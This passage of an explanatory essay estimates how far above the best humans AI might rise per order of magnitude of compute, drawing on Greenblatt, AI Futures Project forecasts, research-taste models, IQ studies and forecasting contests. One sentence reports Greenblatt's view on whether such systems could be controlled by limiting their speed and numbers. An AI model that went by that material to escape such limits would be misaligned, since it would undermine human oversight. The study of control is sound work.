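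| Speed compared with a human worker | 50 times | 190 times |
| Skill at AI research | 0.5 SD below the best human | 6.7 SD above |
| Skill in other research fields | 1 SD below the best human | 6.2 SD above |

The last column comes from multiplying the number of copies by 3⁶ ≈ 730 and the speed by 1.25⁶ ≈ 3.8, and adding 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SD to the skill. Greenblatt rounds up to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, which do the work of 4 billion people. The unrounded figures give 2.8 billion.

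Greenblatt illustrates 6 SD above the best human with a profession of 2 million members. Someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone at 3 SD about 2,700th, and someone at 4 SD 63rd. Someone at 5 SD would be slightly better than the best member. An AI system 6 SD above the best member would therefore be further ahead of that person than that person is ahead of the median. Greenblatt thinks natural human variation reaches its limit somewhere between 7 and 9 SD above the median. His forecast of about 11 SD above the median exceeds that limit but is far below Hsu's 100 SD for an ideal genome.

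### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's first source is exams. On the law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4, without image input, at about the 83rd. On a bell curve those are 0.25 SD below the mean and 0.95 SD above it, so GPT-4 was 1.2 SD better. The same method gives gains of 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 SD on two parts of the GRE (an exam for applicants to graduate school), and 1.9 SD on a school calculus exam. The five gains average 1.2 SD. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs, so the average gain is 0.8 to 1.2 SD per OOM.

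His second source is contests. On the programming site Codeforces and on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, OpenAI's o1 did about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 did about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much computation as o1. Greenblatt finds it plausible that the earlier step was also tenfold, which again gives about 1 SD per OOM.

Brain size points to a much higher figure. One SD of brain volume is about 12 per cent, and multiplying a brain's volume by ten takes

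ln 10 ÷ ln 1.12 ≈ 20 SDs

of brain size. If each of these comes with 0.3 SD of IQ, a tenfold larger brain gains 6 SD. But when developers have ten times as much computation, they usually spend only about half an OOM of it on a larger model and the rest on more data, so 3 SD may be the better comparison. Greenblatt settles on 2 to 6. With the correlation of 0.24 from the largest recent meta-analysis, the two figures fall to 4.9 and 2.4, and with the 0.18 from comparisons of siblings they fall to 3.7 and 1.8.

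Greenblatt also found that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from 2400, about the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best human, between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That is perhaps 1.9 SD for 2.7 times the computation, or more than 4 SD per order of magnitude. He warns that comparing two moments within a single run can make progress look too fast, and guesses that the true rate is closer to 2 to 4 SD per order of magnitude, or about 1 if the program is not allowed to search ahead while it plays.

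The history of Go programs suggests a far lower number. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 246 rating points. At that rate, and if their rating scale matches DeepMind's, the 1,600 points from 2400 to 4000 would take 6.5 OOMs of computation. Dividing 1.9 SD by 6.5 OOMs gives 0.3 SD per OOM. The gain per OOM of effective compute would be smaller, since the algorithms improved as well.

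| Evidence | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| Go programs since 1990 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| o1-preview to o1 to o3 in contests | 1 |
| One AlphaGo Zero training run | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

Greenblatt chose a figure slightly higher than the evidence from language models suggests, for three reasons. The brain data raise his estimate. The contest results may be too low, because OpenAI scaled up only one of the two stages of training. And if AI has already automated AI research, that is some evidence that extra effective compute brings large returns. He thinks a company that put everything into ability rather than speed or cost would get only slightly more, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SD per OOM.

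The exam and contest figures deserve the most weight because they come from the same kind of system as the forecast, but they still aren't precise enough to support a second digit. At 0.8 SD per OOM, six OOMs would leave AI 3.8 SD above the best human in most fields instead of 6.2. Greenblatt thinks a difference of this size matters in practice. In his view, people could probably not control his median system with methods like today's, but they might just manage to control one 4 SD above the human range if they strictly limited its speed and numbers.

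He checks the result with a second method that does not use effective compute. Suppose the median employee of an AI company is 1.5 SD above the median of the wider field, the company's best few researchers are 4.5 SD above it, and AI takes two years of ordinary progress to get from the first level to the second. Five years of ordinary progress would then cover two and a half such gaps, or 7.5 SD, close to the 7.2 from the first method. But the two-year figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. If crossing the gap took three years, the gain over five years would be 5 SD.

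### Twenty Earths or eight hundred

Greenblatt also offers a simpler model, in which each OOM improves AI's rank in a profession 20-fold. A system as good as the 1,000th best software engineer becomes as good as the 50th best. To extend the model beyond first place, he imagines additional Earths with their own engineers. One more OOM takes a system from first place on our Earth to being as good as the best engineer across 20 Earths.

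The two models differ in how the tail of the distribution thins out. In the rank model, every OOM makes an equally good human 20 times rarer. On a bell curve, 1.2 SD makes such a person rarer by a factor that depends on the starting point:

| Step of 1.2 SD, counted from the median | Factor by which equally good people become rarer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 | 4 |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | 14 |
| 2.4 to 3.6 | 52 |
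| 3.6 to 4.8 | 200 |
| 4.8 to 6.0 | 800 |
| 6.0 to 7.2 | 3,300 |

If c is the number of OOMs above the median, the share of people still better than the AI falls exponentially in the rank model, as 10^(−1.3c). On a bell curve, it falls roughly as 10^(−0.31c²), which is eventually much faster, whatever the constants, because the exponent contains the square of c.

The models give similar results for ordinary professionals but diverge near the top. In the rank model, a system that starts as the 100th best in its field and gains 6 OOMs ends up as good as the best person across about a million Earths, which is 7.1 SD above the median in a profession of 2 million people per Earth. The SD model puts the same system at about 11 SD, a level that would take roughly 3 × 10²¹ Earths to produce by chance.

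Greenblatt prefers standard deviations (SDs) overall, but thinks the rank model may be more accurate around the top of the human range, where the SD model predicts faster progress than AI has historically made. Above that range, he thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow, based on the example of Go. A Go program built today with a very large training budget might have 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human, and he believes it would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths.

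That argument is weaker than it looks, because at a factor of 20 per OOM the rank model reaches a billion Earths after 6.9 OOMs, which is inside his range. The example counts against the rank model only if the true gap is nearer 3 OOMs than 8. Nobody knows how well the best player from a billion Earths would play, either. Beyond some point, imagining more Earths stops being useful, because human brains have physical limits that no number of extra people would overcome. Greenblatt accepts this, and suggests treating the SDs as a measure of whatever underlying cause makes some people better than others, extended to levels that no human could reach.

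### Superintelligence as a multiple of a human gap

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds the human spread into its definitions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI takes over AI research and tracks when it reaches a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Level of ability |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the top human researcher and can fully automate AI research |
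| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These definitions avoid a difficulty with words such as "vastly better" by using a familiar gap as their yardstick. But that gap can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the top researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median one. As a difference, the gap is 2.7 times the median, and adding twice that to the top researcher's level gives 3.7 + 5.4 = 9.1 times the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* that they mean ratios. The AI must therefore be 3.7² ≈ 14 times as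 good as the top researcher, which makes it 3.7³ ≈ 51 times as good as the median one.

The definitions also depend on how many people there are to be best among. If skill in ratios follows a bell curve, doubling the gap means doubling the number of SDs:

| Best of | SDs above the median | AI that exceeds the best by twice the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 2 million professionals | 5 | 15 |
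| Everyone alive | 6.3 | 19 |

Greenblatt's system, at about 11 SD, would count as superintelligent by the first row but not by the second. At 1.2 SD per OOM, it would need about three more OOMs to meet the second. The AI Futures Project compares the superintelligent researcher with a company's own staff and superintelligence with a whole profession, so superintelligence is the harder milestone because it involves both a wider range of tasks and a larger comparison group.

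In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to build a superintelligent AI researcher, starting from a superhuman one and using no AI help or additional computing power. Their median was 19 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.3 to 380 years. For the further step to superintelligence, the median was 95 years and the interval was 2.4 to a million years. They then assumed that AI would speed up the work 25-fold at the superhuman researcher, 250-fold at the superintelligent researcher and 2,000-fold at superintelligence, which reduced the medians to about four and five months. The gap between humans defines the target capability fairly precisely, but it provides almost no information about how long that capability will take to reach.

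### What nine SDs of research taste are worth

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. The AI Futures Project expects it to matter more than coding once AI can write all the code, because researchers would then be waiting mainly for computers to run their experiments. If a researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much from each experiment, doubling everyone's taste is as good as running every experiment twice as fast.

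The model assumes that taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand, 3.1 SD above the median, has 3.7. The SD of the logarithm is therefore

ln 3.7 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.42

which is slightly less than the spread of 0.5 that fits Prechelt's programmers. On this assumption, a company that could replace all its researchers with copies of the best one would multiply its average taste by about 3.4. This is a modest figure for a profession in which pay differs a hundredfold.

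Each additional SD multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5. Rounding 3.1 SD to 3, a researcher 9 SD above the median has a taste of 3.7^(9/3) ≈ 51. With the unrounded figure it is 45. On a bell curve only about one person in 10¹⁹ would be that far above the median, so nobody has ever seen such a researcher, and the result depends heavily on the spread that the forecaster starts with:

| SD of the logarithm of taste | Best in a thousand | 9 SD above the median |
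|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (AI Futures Project) | 3.7 | 45 |
| 0.5 (programmers' working times) | 4.7 | 90 |
| 1 (the example for Shockley's scientists) | 22 | 8,100 |

The evidence for a constant factor per SD comes from a survey that asked 12 people how researchers compare. From their answers, the AI Futures Project calculated how much taste grows per SD between the 90th percentile and the top, and compared this with the growth per SD between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 means the factor is the same in both ranges. The median ratio was 1.01 if respondents were thinking of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100.

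Both figures are close to 1, as the model requires, but small departures from 1 matter a great deal at 9 SD. Suppose the growth rate changes steadily with each SD, by just enough to produce the survey's ratios, and the best in a thousand still has a taste of 3.7. A ratio of 1.01 then puts the taste of a researcher at 9 SD at about 53, and a ratio of 0.95 puts it at about 18. We can't tell from twelve people's opinions which ratio is right. The survey weakly supports the assumption within the human range but provides no evidence for it beyond that range.

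The model includes an upper limit on taste, so taste grows more slowly than exponentially at high levels, and the constant factor is an approximation for the region around the human range. The level of that limit is another guess.

In the AI Futures model, AI taste, measured in human SDs, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as ability does in Greenblatt's model. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), taste in the AI Futures model rises by 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If such a year adds 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, taste rises by 2.5 SD per OOM, about double the 1.2 SD per OOM in Greenblatt's model.

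The slope can decide whether progress speeds up by itself. Suppose each doubling of effective compute makes taste 2^m times as good, while each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one require 2^β times as much research effort, because the easy ideas are gone. If hardware and coding stay fixed, the rate of progress then changes by a factor of 2^(m − β) at each doubling. If m is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

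If the spread of taste is 0.42, a gain of 2.5 SD per OOM makes m about 0.46, and a gain of 1.2 SD makes it about 0.22. If β were 0.3, each doubling would take about 10 per cent less time than the last with the larger gain, and 6 per cent more with the smaller. Better measurements could therefore change the forecast a great deal. Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) put the trend from their own test of research judgement into the model. This raised the forecast chance of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

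### The update of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive settings of their model had given this a chance of under 4 per cent.

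All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. They reached these views by comparing several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
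| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

In the typical run behind the first row, AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and needed another 3.1 SD to match the best in a thousand. At double the 2025 pace of 3 SD a year, that takes about half a year, which agrees well with February 2027. The whole forecast therefore depends on where AI stands on the human scale today and how fast it is improving, and neither is easy to measure.

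The update also includes a toy model by Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself. Lifland and colleagues report that, in the model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements can sustain themselves without more hardware.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because they rely heavily on the same company. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. In informal polls, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious factor of 7, but now considers even that absurd. Forecasters commonly assume that the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers. On that assumption, working 7 times as fast is equivalent to having 7² = 49 times as many people, so Anthropic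 should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of headcount to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies they work only √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3 times as fast with the newest models.

Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments is about as important. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

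These objections concern the cause of the acceleration, so they weaken the methods that start from AI's contribution the most. The straight-line extrapolation of taste uses only the recent pace, whatever caused it, but it would still fail if that pace came from a burst of spending on experiments that Anthropic could not sustain. There is some reason to expect the pace to last, since METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

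### Fifty IQ points per OOM

A contributor to the forum LessWrong made a different conversion in 2026, from effective compute to IQ, by comparing the widths of two S-shaped curves. AI models typically go from solving 10 per cent of a benchmark to solving 90 per cent as training compute grows by half an order of magnitude (OOM) to two OOMs, or about one on average. The chance that a person answers a given IQ test question correctly rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of 25 to 70 IQ points or more, or about 50 on average. If the two curves describe the same thing, one OOM is worth about 50 IQ points, though the contributor considers anything from 25 to 100 plausible.

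This is an attempt to give IQ a second scale, one that continues above the human range. On that scale, an IQ of 300 corresponds to four OOMs more effective compute than an average person's IQ, regardless of how rare a person with an IQ of 300 would be. The 90 points from 3 SD below the mean to 3 SD above it correspond to about 1.8 OOMs, so at one OOM a year AI would cross the human range in less than two years. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 OOMs, and the contributor doubts that hardware, algorithms and electricity together could provide that many without enormous economic growth.

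AI has progressed more slowly on actual IQ tests. Maxim Lott's project TrackingAI gives models offline questions that probably weren't in their training data. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that rate, crossing the same 90 points would take about five years. A model that scores 125 answers as many questions correctly as someone who outscores 95 per cent of people, but it may lack that person's other abilities.

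The contributor thinks the lower figure is an underestimate because AI's abilities are uneven, so it masters the questions at different times and its total score rises more slowly. This explains the difference well, but most jobs resemble the whole test more than a single question, so the explanation doesn't make 50 the better number for forecasts.

Other readers objected that the shape of the curves comes from how tests are designed. Designers pick questions slightly too hard for current models, nobody publishes a benchmark that AI has already mastered, and scores on any fixed test flatten as they approach 100 per cent. These readers argued that the curves would therefore look much the same whether AI was improving quickly or slowly. The contributor replied that plotting scores against the logarithm of compute gives symmetrical curves of similar width, and that this is the simplest description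 of the data.

The reply supports a logarithmic scale but not the figure of 50 IQ points per OOM. If a benchmark takes one OOM to master and its designers add harder questions so that it takes three, the conversion falls from 50 IQ points per OOM to 17, even though the models and the IQ test haven't changed. The calculation also compares AI performance on whole benchmarks with human performance on single questions. The contributor has proposed a proper test, measuring both curves on the same unpublished questions, but nobody seems to have carried it out.

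At 15 IQ points per SD, Greenblatt's 1.2 SD comes to 18 points, which is about a third of 50 and close to the TrackingAI result. But the two SDs describe different populations. The 15-point SD is the spread among everyone of the same age. Greenblatt's SD is meant to be the spread within a profession, after schools and employers have selected its members. However, he estimates it partly from exams such as the SAT, which a much wider range of people take. If physicists' IQs had an SD of 10, and skill at physics depended only on IQ, 1.2 SD among physicists would be 12 IQ points.

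Skill at physics also depends on training, so a physicist who is 1.2 SD better than a colleague may not have a higher IQ. Steve Faloon gained nearly 50 SD in digit span from a few hundred hours of practice. Converting that gain into IQ points would give more than 700. An SD of professional skill and an SD of IQ are different units, so the 18 points are useful only for checking that two rough estimates have the same order of magnitude.

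### Does the line continue past the best human?

Each of these forecasts extends a relationship that holds among people, or among models up to about the human level, beyond that range. Chess gives some support for this, since programs improved about as fast after passing the best human as before. Recent progress in mathematics also shows no sign of slowing at that point.

Chess programs, however, did not depend on human play for most of their improvement. Language models begin by learning from text that people wrote, which probably makes it easier to catch up with people. To go further, developers need better training data than people produce. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so models can generate such data themselves. In geology or town planning, somebody has to collect it. The LessWrong contributor therefore expects AI progress to slow somewhat after passing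 the human range, and expects AI to get further ahead of people in mathematics than in most other subjects.

Greenblatt argues cautiously for extending the trend beyond the human range. The best researchers at an AI company seem to get far more out of its computers than the median researcher does. If the returns to skill are still large between the very good and the best, they are unlikely to vanish just above the best. But his forecast extends further above the top of the human range than the top is above the median, and he thinks it plausible that returns diminish sharply just a little above the top.

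Tadepalli raises the separate problem that superhuman skill at AI research may not produce superhuman skill at everything else. People who expect slow progress usually think the broader skill requires data from the rest of the economy, which AI researchers can't collect by working faster. METR's evidence comes entirely from AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

The model by ronbodkin quantifies this bottleneck by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a large one. AI can practise this because researchers can check the answer within weeks, so ronbodkin keeps the AI Futures Project's rate of 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The second is judging whether a gain on the chosen measure makes AI more useful in the real world. Feedback on that is slow and easy to misread, so ronbodkin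 assumes only 0.5 SD a year. A system that started at the human median would need about one year of ordinary progress to match the best in a thousand at the first skill, and about six at the second. If both skills improve at 3 SD a year, the model predicts that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. With the slower rate for the second skill, the date moves to February 2029. The 0.5 SD figure is a guess, and the forecast is very sensitive to the slower skill because an experiment's useful result depends on both.

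## Whether more ability keeps paying off above the best human

An AI system several SDs better than the best researcher would change little if extra ability stopped paying off at about that researcher's level. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued something close to this in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Part of his evidence was the lives of very clever people. That part of the argument has five steps:

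1. If brainpower were what held people back, people with exceptional IQs would achieve exceptional things in proportion.
2. They seldom do.
3. So circumstances, such as upbringing, tools and the knowledge of the day, hold people back more than their brains do.
4. Circumstances would hold back a machine with a superhuman brain in the same way.
5. So such a machine would achieve little more than a clever person does.

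Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) responds to Chollet's essay passage by passage and quotes his claim that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence".

Taken literally, the first step fails because IQ has no true zero, so achievement "in proportion" to an IQ of 170 has no definite meaning. But data can test the weaker claim that people at the very top of the range achieve more than people just below them.

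### Fifty thousand people with an IQ of 170

Mind Matters (2018) quotes some of Chollet's examples. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly had an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124. Chollet contrasts them with the roughly 50,000 living people who have IQs of 170 or more, few of whom will solve a problem as important as Watson's.

The figure of 50,000 is probably too high. With the usual SD of 15, an IQ of 170 is 4.67 SD above the mean, and about 11,500 of the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 would score that high. An SD of 16, which some older tests used, gives about 46,000.

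A long list of great scientists with IQs in the 120s can exist even if people at the top have an enormous advantage, because far more people have IQs in the 120s. On the same bell curve, about 500 million people had IQs between 120 and 130, or roughly 45,000 for each person at 170 or above. If someone at 170 or above were a thousand times as likely to make a discovery like Watson's as someone in the 120s, the people in the 120s would still make 45 such discoveries for each one made by the people at 170 or above.

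Single scores are also unreliable. Feynman's came from a school test, and he later finished among the top five in the Putnam mathematics competition.

### Within the top 1 per cent

A better test is to find very able children and see what becomes of them. The psychologist Julian Stanley began this in 1971 with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 people. Children who scored in the top 3 per cent on a school test could take the SAT at 12 or 13, four or five years early. Most of them would have got the maximum score on tests meant for their own age, which would have hidden the differences between them.

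*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that 30 per cent of those who scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part of the SAT before age 13 (the top 1 in 200) earned doctorates. Among those who scored at least 700 (the top 1 in 10,000), 50 per cent did. About 1 per cent of Americans have a doctorate. On a bell curve, the two cut-offs correspond to IQs of about 139 and 156, so doctorates become more common with ability even well above the level at which ability supposedly stops mattering.

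Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, find the same pattern in outcomes other than doctorates, which could be a special case because universities select students partly by tests. They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have published scientific work, secured a patent or reached the top 5 per cent of incomes. Similar differences remained after researchers controlled for people's level of education and the standing of their universities.

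Chollet is right that most very able people lead fairly ordinary professional lives. Lubinski and Benbow's review includes two samples of people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children. In one, 15 per cent held a patent, and in the other 9 per cent did. Those rates are about ten times the usual one, but more than 85 per cent of the people across the two samples had never patented anything.

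The study also intervened in the children's education. According to a reader of the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, the writer Erik Hoel has objected that 95 per cent of the participants in one part of the study had used some form of accelerated schooling. This makes comparisons with the general public hard to interpret. It is less of a problem for comparisons within the top 1 per cent, unless the most able got much more help than the rest, which they may have done because they could move through school faster.

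Why do so many people believe that ability stops mattering above some threshold? Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, blame studies that look only at experts, who differ too little in ability for a relationship to show up. Suppose ability and achievement have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. In the top 1 per cent by ability, the SD of ability is only 0.31 of its usual size, and the correlation falls to

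0.5 × 0.31 ÷ √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.31²) ≈ 0.18

An extra point of ability still brings as much extra achievement as before. But ability now explains 3 per cent of the variance in achievement instead of 25, so a small study would probably miss the effect.

### Top earners in Sweden

The best evidence for Chollet's second step comes from Swedish army records. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the test scores of 59,000 men, taken at 18 or 19, with their wages around age 40. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

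A level of only 1 SD is to be expected even if the relationship between ability and earnings never levels off. If both followed bell curves, with a correlation of 0.4 throughout, the top 1 per cent of earners would average 0.4 × 2.67 ≈ 1.07 SD above the mean in ability. Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015) found a similar level among chief executives of large Swedish companies, whose median was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, or about 0.95 SD above the mean. Chief executives were also taller than other men and scored higher on non-cognitive traits.

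Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that could explain why average ability levels off and then dips among top earners. In the model, early success makes later success more likely. Exceptionally able people do well anyway, so luck can't add much to their results. Moderately able people can reach the very top if they are lucky, and they outnumber the exceptional people there because there are so many more of them to begin with. The most successful people are therefore less able, on average, than the people just below them, even though greater ability improves everybody's chances.

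This is one way the Swedish and American findings could both be true. The American study starts with people's ability and follows their later outcomes, whereas the Swedish study starts with earnings and compares the ability of people at each level. The studies also define success differently, so a mathematician with a doctorate, twenty papers and a professor's salary is a success in the American data but not a top earner in the Swedish data.

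The ranges of ability in the two studies hardly overlap, either. The Swedish test has a nine-point scale. About 15 per cent of the men scored 8 or 9, according to the paper as quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). By design, a score of 9 on such a scale starts about 1.75 SD above the mean. Everyone in the top 1 per cent, which starts at 2.33 SD, would therefore have scored 9, so the test could not have detected any of the differences the American study measured.

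But the ceiling can't by itself explain why the Swedish line flattens, because the top earners' average was well below it. If ability had kept rising with pay, the share of men scoring 9 would have kept rising too. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, points out that in Sweden this share fell steeply among the top 3 per cent of earners. In Finland, which gave its conscripts a similar test, the share kept rising and reached 29 per cent among the top 1 per cent.

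Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö covering more than 350,000 men each in Norway and Finland. In both countries, the top 1 per cent of earners scored 1 SD higher than median earners, and the relationship between scores and earnings was steepest at the top. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. Because two large samples contradict it, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence of a general rule. Chollet's second step holds only in the sense that ability does not guarantee success.

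### A wider range of minds

Even if extra ability did stop helping people, the fourth step would not follow. Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's reply that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. A machine's brain could be both. The cleverest chimpanzee has little more power over the world than other chimpanzees, and someone who generalised from that would have wrongly concluded that no mind could build a rocket.

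Chollet answers that rockets come from civilisation. People had much the same brains 10,000 years ago, and a clever child born then would never have learned to read. This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, since some of our lead over them comes from accumulated knowledge. But that knowledge doesn't explain the whole lead. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn calculus, because how much anyone can gain from accumulated knowledge depends on their brain.

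The argument is also weaker against AI than it was in 2017. Chollet wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", but developers train language models on a large part of everything people have written, so these systems start with the knowledge of civilisation. How much more an abler mind could do with that knowledge depends on the task.

### Forecasts that run into noise

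In some tasks, missing information limits performance. More intelligence helps a weather forecaster use the available measurements well, but it can't replace missing ones. Nobody can measure today's weather perfectly, and small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and extending it by ten days requires an initial error 32 times smaller (2⁵).

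Human forecasters had not reached that limit for hurricanes. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center through early September. The model predicted the paths of storms up to 30 per cent better at five days, but was only about as good at predicting their strength. On the assumption that errors double every two days, each extra day of lead time requires cutting the remaining initial error by 29 per cent.

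Political and economic events have the same problem, and there it is harder to tell how close anybody is to the limit. Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 will score on average

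0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

while one who says 60 will score 0.22. Without further information, no mind can do better than 0.21. The 0.01 between a perfect forecaster and one who is always ten points off is also hard to detect. After 100 such questions the worse forecaster would still be ahead about one time in seven, and a statistically significant difference would typically take more than 300.

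This makes the dispute over AI and superforecasters hard to settle. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them. *AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this test. By the institute's figures, superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 points around then. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the two would draw level in November 2026. The best model in that comparison scored 0.102, which puts the superforecasters at about 0.085 (lower scores are better). A forecaster who was always 88.5 per cent confident, and right that often, would score 0.102, and the same forecaster at 90.6 per cent would score 0.085.

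Parity seems to have come a little early. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, by the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But "indistinguishable" means only that the data could not rule out a tie. The institute acknowledged that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions.

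Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. The people in the 2024 sample worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Some questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, suit a system that can look up a lot of data. The company also stresses that AI systems may be copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

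A system could also pass the test by luck. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, noted that this will eventually happen if enough systems take it. If 50 slightly inferior systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finishing ahead of the superforecasters, at least one would do so 92 per cent of the time.

Good Judgment's own counterexample is no stronger. Before the US Federal Reserve's decision of September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But a cut was only about 1.09 times as likely if the true chance was 100 per cent as if it was 92 per cent. Scott Alexander's post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which set off the dispute, gives stronger evidence because it covers a longer record. It shows professional forecasters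 on the website Metaculus well ahead of standard AI models as of May 2026, though systems built specially for forecasting do better than the standard models.

The most informative result comes from Dominus (2026), which checked whether any of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August beat the market price they were given. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. So the best AI and the best people both score near the market price, as one would expect if the price already contained most of the available information. It could also be that neither is good enough yet to find what the market misses. Nobody observes the true probabilities, so the scores can't show how much room for improvement is left.

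Even a small edge can be worth a lot to someone who uses it repeatedly. A trader who can tell that a contract selling for 60 cents is worth 70 makes an average profit of 17 per cent on each one. Noise limits how well anyone can predict a single event, but it doesn't limit what they can win over many bets in the same way.

### Hard diagnoses

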